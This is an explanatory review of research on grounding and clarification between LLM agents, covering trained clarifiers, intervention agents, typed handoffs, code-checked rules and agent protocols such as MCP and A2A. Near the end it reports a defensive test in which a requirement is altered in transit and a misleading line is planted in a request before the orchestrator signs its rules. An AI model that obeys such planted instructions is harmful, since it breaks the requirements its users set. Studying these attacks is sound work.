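|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to ask every time | 0.18 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted to answer directly | 0.31 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompted to choose | 0.48 | 33% | 41% |
| Trained on example conversations | 0.58 | 0% | 0% |
| Also rewarded for right answers | 0.68 | 9% | 4% |
| CIGAsk without the bonus | 0.74 | 17% | 4% |
| CIGAsk without information gain | 0.74 | 76% | 17% |
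| CIGAsk | 0.80 | 87% | 26% |

The bonus mostly determined how often the model asked, and the information gain made its questions more useful. But nearly half of the improvement over the model trained on examples came from the ordinary reward for correct answers, under which the model hardly asked. CIGAsk also asks many needless questions. Only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so at these rates about three in five of its questions would be about clear requests.

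Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, apply the idea to agents that use tools. Their clarifier watches an agent serve a simulated customer of a shop or an airline, and can question the customer after a tool returns a result. The reward measures how much an exchange reveals about the customer's goal:

R = [log P(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log P(*G* | *x*)] / *L*

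Here *G* is a written statement of the goal, *L* is its length in tokens, *x* is the conversation so far, *Q* is the question and *A* is the answer. During training, the average reward rose to about 0.15, which means the typical exchange made each token of the true goal about 16% more probable. Asking nothing earns zero, while a distracting question that lowers the probability earns a negative reward.

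The simulated customer gave information only in reply to specific, relevant questions, so the clarifier could not earn the reward by asking just anything. Deng and colleagues also trained a clarifier by rewarding questions that a model judge considered good. It did as well as their main one on the shop tasks it was trained on, but success on the airline tasks fell to 8.0%, compared with 14.3% with no clarifier and 17.3% with their main one.

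The two teams disagree about which model should calculate the reward. Deng and colleagues used the clarifier they were training and saw stable progress. When Li and colleagues also used the model they were training, the answer score fell from 0.80 to 0.61, probably because the measure kept changing along with the model. The teams used different tasks and algorithms, so the question is still open.

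Both methods also require the right answer or the true goal during training. A developer could supply this for practice tasks between agents, where an orchestrator has the full request and a subagent has part of it. But the orchestrator should sometimes lack the answer during training, because a subagent trained only with partners that always have it might learn to trust whatever reply it gets.

### A third party that interrupts

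In both methods, the model learns to ask about what it doesn't know. Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, instead trained an outside "intervention agent" to interrupt a group whose members hold conflicting beliefs. The agent is meant to add "friction" by prompting the group to slow down and re-examine its assumptions, not to give answers.

One of their tasks is a well-known logic puzzle. Four cards show D, A, 4 and 7, and the group must choose which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is A and 7, because an odd number on the back of A or a vowel on the back of 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, although nothing on its back could break the rule.

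The group may not take an intervention as the agent meant it. Suppose that the agent suggests an odd number in place of the 4, and the group hears this as an addition and chooses A, 4 and 7. Nath and colleagues describe the problem with a formula:

P(*a*) = Σ π_I(*a′*) × π_C(*a* | *a′*)

Here π_I is the probability that the agent suggests *a′*, and π_C is the probability that the group turns *a′* into *a*. The sum runs over everything the agent might suggest. If the agent always suggests replacing the 4, but the group understands this only 60% of the time, that suggestion has a 60% chance of producing the intended change. Nath and colleagues prove that common ways of training a model on preferred and rejected responses are optimal only if the group does not alter the suggestions.

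The researchers then compared six ways of training an intervention agent by placing the trained agents in groups of GPT-4o-mini agents. In half the tests, they told the group to acknowledge each intervention but not use it.

| Training of the intervention agent | Correct card choices | Correct when told not to use interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Their method for friction | 48.5% | 52.6% |
| Preferred and rejected responses (DPO) | 41.8% | 42.8% |
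| Imitating whole conversations | 36.9% | 47.4% |
| Imitating single responses | 35.5% | 28.3% |

Their method did best in both conditions, but the reason is unclear. Its training objective has no term for how the group alters a suggestion, so the proof doesn't explain the method's advantage. Groups also did slightly better when told not to use its interventions. Nath and colleagues suggest that repeating and rephrasing the claims helped the group converge. With only 50 conversations per condition, chance could also explain a difference of that size.

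A more basic problem is that the results include no group that worked without an intervention agent, so they can't show that interrupting helps at all. The agents had also trained on thousands of versions of the same puzzle, which always has the same kind of solution. In a sample conversation from a shorter version of the paper (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2026), the intervention agent asks whether checking the 4 reveals anything crucial about vowels, which comes close to giving the answer.

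Their second task, working out the weights of coloured blocks, shows why a large common ground isn't a good goal in itself. Groups with the DPO agent ended with an average of 5.7 agreed claims, and groups with the agent trained for friction with 5.1. But on average, 16.6% of the DPO groups' agreed claims were wrong at each turn, compared with 7.1% for the other groups.

### New partners, newer models and equal cost

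A remedy tested with one set of partners may have adapted to their habits. The best check on this comes from Deng and colleagues, who trained a clarifier of 1.7 billion parameters once and then attached it to five different agents. They also tried a larger model in the same role without training it for the task.

| Tasks completed by the agent | No clarifier | Untrained Qwen3 8B | Trained Qwen3 1.7B |
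|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 32B | 15.0% | 13.5% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.4% | 11.9% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.7% | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 39.6% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.7% | 34.0% | 40.0% |

All five agents did better with the trained clarifier. The average gain in these rows is 3.4 points, slightly less than the 3.7 that the paper reports. The 3.4 average gives the 50 airline tasks as much weight as the 115 shop tasks, and weighting every task equally reduces it to about 2.6 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained as much from the untrained clarifier, but the untrained clarifier asked about four times as many questions.

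When Deng and colleagues gave the Qwen3 8B agent the customer's full intentions at the start, it still completed only 18% of the tasks. A clarifier that asked what the customer wanted therefore could not have prevented most of the agent's failures.

There is less evidence on how the other methods work with new partners. Lin and colleagues trained AgentAsk in one system and moved it to others, but all of them used GPT-4o-mini. Li and colleagues retrained CIGAsk for each new dataset. The intervention agents worked only with GPT-4o-mini.

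None of these trials used the strongest models of late 2026, which could benefit either less or more. In the tests with a second matching record, the newest models already looked up that record whenever search results contained a hint of it, so a clarifier may have fewer such mistakes to prevent. But the two strongest agents in Deng and colleagues' study gained the most, perhaps because they made better use of the answers.

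The trials of AgentAsk and the information-gain clarifier also didn't control for the number of model calls. Both systems made extra calls, and the systems without them didn't get the same number of calls to check their own work. In Deng and colleagues' study, the clarifier added an average of 0.3 steps per task, but DeepSeek-R1 took about four more steps with it and Qwen3 32B took about four fewer. A fair trial would let one group of agents ask questions and get answers, and give a second group the same number of calls for private checking. A third group could ask questions but get replies with no new information. If the third group improved as much as the first, the benefit would come from pausing to think and not from the partner's answers.

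### The case for dialogue as joint action

Designers disagree about whether agents should become better at conversation or need less of it. İnan and colleagues argue for better conversation. They say that in most systems an agent plans privately and uses language to give instructions or report results. They want dialogue to be part of the planning, with agents proposing a plan, acknowledging or repairing it, and committing to it. An agent would treat asking a question as one of its possible actions and weigh it against the others, much as in the value-of-asking rule.

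They also want a shared record, separate from each agent's private notes. A claim would enter it only after one agent had presented it and the others had accepted it. Agents could then tell which claims the group had settled and which someone had only mentioned.

Their strongest argument is that a detailed message format works only if its designer knows in advance what partners might misunderstand. Agents that can repair misunderstandings can send a short message and deal with trouble when it arises, which is the principle of least collaborative effort. For example, the eight agents discussed rounding in every run without settling it. A format would have helped only if its designer had thought of rounding, but a record of commitments would have shown that the question was still open.

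However, the paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and it assumes that the agents cooperate in good faith. Reaching a commitment also isn't always enough. The Claude Opus 4.8 agents agreed on a design and then both wrote the code for it.

There is some evidence that agents can follow a simple clarification procedure. In *LexiCoord*, a game by Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), two people and four language model agents choose a meaning for an ambiguous word. If they disagree, they see each other's reasons and choose again. The group agreed in 99% of games, and on the first attempt in about 70%. But the result measures only agreement, and the group could have settled on a meaning the speaker never intended. The agents also tended to converge once the two people did.

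### The case for needing less dialogue

The opposing view is that the best way to prevent misunderstandings is to avoid the situations that give rise to them. One way is to use a single agent, which has no partner to misunderstand. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on financial rules in which the loss of policy facts rose from 0% with one agent to 85% when an orchestrator passed work to subagents. Where the work needs several agents, developers can give each one the full request or the record of earlier work. Pairs of coding agents did much better when each agent knew the other's request and did not have to discover it through conversation.

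But a long task doesn't always fit in one agent's context, and the agent's own summaries lose information too. Shared context can also spread mistakes, as it did when strong models were given weaker models' reasoning, and it can make a reviewer less independent.

Typed messages are a compromise in which the sender fills in named fields and software can reject a message with a field missing. This approach works well for İnan and colleagues' example of the meeting at 2 PM, because a calendar format can require a time zone. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a booking agent receives a form with no departure airport and stops to ask for one. Missing information is easier to notice in an empty field than in a vague sentence, so a format can prompt grounding as well as replace it.

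Passing information directly can also keep requirements from being weakened. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied "blockers", conditions that must hold before an agent may act. Every blocker was preserved when the next agent received the recorded state directly. When the agent received a summary or a plan instead, a requirement often became a caveat that the agent could acknowledge and set aside.

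A typed format doesn't guarantee common ground, since a model still has to fill in the fields. In *Facts Without Rules* (2026), Chen and colleagues compared five kinds of handoff, from free text to a typed form, and reported that the typed form didn't reliably do better.

Chen and colleagues ran a more detailed comparison. An orchestrator read a business request with two firm requirements, two workers each proposed some of the settings, and another agent combined their proposals into a decision. In one version, the orchestrator copied each requirement word for word and translated it into a rule that ordinary code could check, such as a limit on a sum. If the decision broke a rule, the agent got one chance to fix it. If the revised decision still broke a rule, the system made no decision.

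| Qwen3 8B, 48 tasks | Correct decision | Broke a requirement | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Typed fields | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Typed fields and a model as checker | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| Orchestrator's rules, checked by code | 47.9% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| Perfect rules, checked by code | 60.4% | 0% | 39.6% |

Typed fields alone helped little. Checking prevented most of the bad decisions, but mainly by stopping the system from deciding, since correct decisions rose by only about four points. No violations occurred with perfect rules, so the remaining ones came from the orchestrator's translation. Checking with code used 22% more tokens than typed fields alone, and checking with a model used 52% more.

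The remedy didn't carry over to other models. With typed fields alone, gpt-oss-20b produced violations in only 2.8% of tasks, so there was little to fix. Adding rules checked by code lowered the model's share of correct decisions by 33 percentage points. A check built for a model that often forgets requirements can hinder a model that rarely forgets them.

### What a protocol can guarantee

Protocols apply the same idea to whole systems. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different companies find each other and delegate tasks. Each A2A agent publishes a card describing what it can do but keeps its memory and reasoning private.

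The case for such protocols is strong when agents would otherwise have to improvise. The protocols specify how to address a message, what form it takes and what a tool accepts, so agents that have never interacted don't have to work this out in conversation. With suitable supporting software, the protocols can also ensure that a message arrives or report that it didn't.

Fixed formats can't make the receiver interpret a message as the sender meant it. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) gives the example of a tool called book_flight. MCP can specify that the tool needs a date in a certain format, but it can't ensure that the agent calling the tool understands what it will do. The agent might think it is reserving a seat when it is paying for one. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) relies on A2A to carry negotiation and the search for consensus, but notes that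 the specification doesn't define either.

A digital signature can reveal that a message was changed after signing, but not that the sender misunderstood the request before signing. Chen and colleagues altered a requirement on its way to the other agents. Without a signature, the system made a decision that broke a requirement in 79.2% of runs. This never happened with a signature, because the system detected the change and stopped. They then planted a misleading line in the request before the orchestrator wrote and signed its rules. Violations rose from 14.6% to 37.5%, even though every signature in those runs was valid.

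Some protocols go further and define conversational moves. According to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), the Agent Communication Protocol, developed by IBM Research, has message types for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering. These resemble the moves that İnan and colleagues want agents to learn, and software can immediately check whether a proposal has been answered. But an "accept" message is no better evidence of understanding than "OK" in a sentence. A developer could require more evidence, for example by making an agent state the default values it will use when it accepts a task. In the Jinja case, software could then have compared the two agents' defaults and found that they disagreed about "CA" and "ca".
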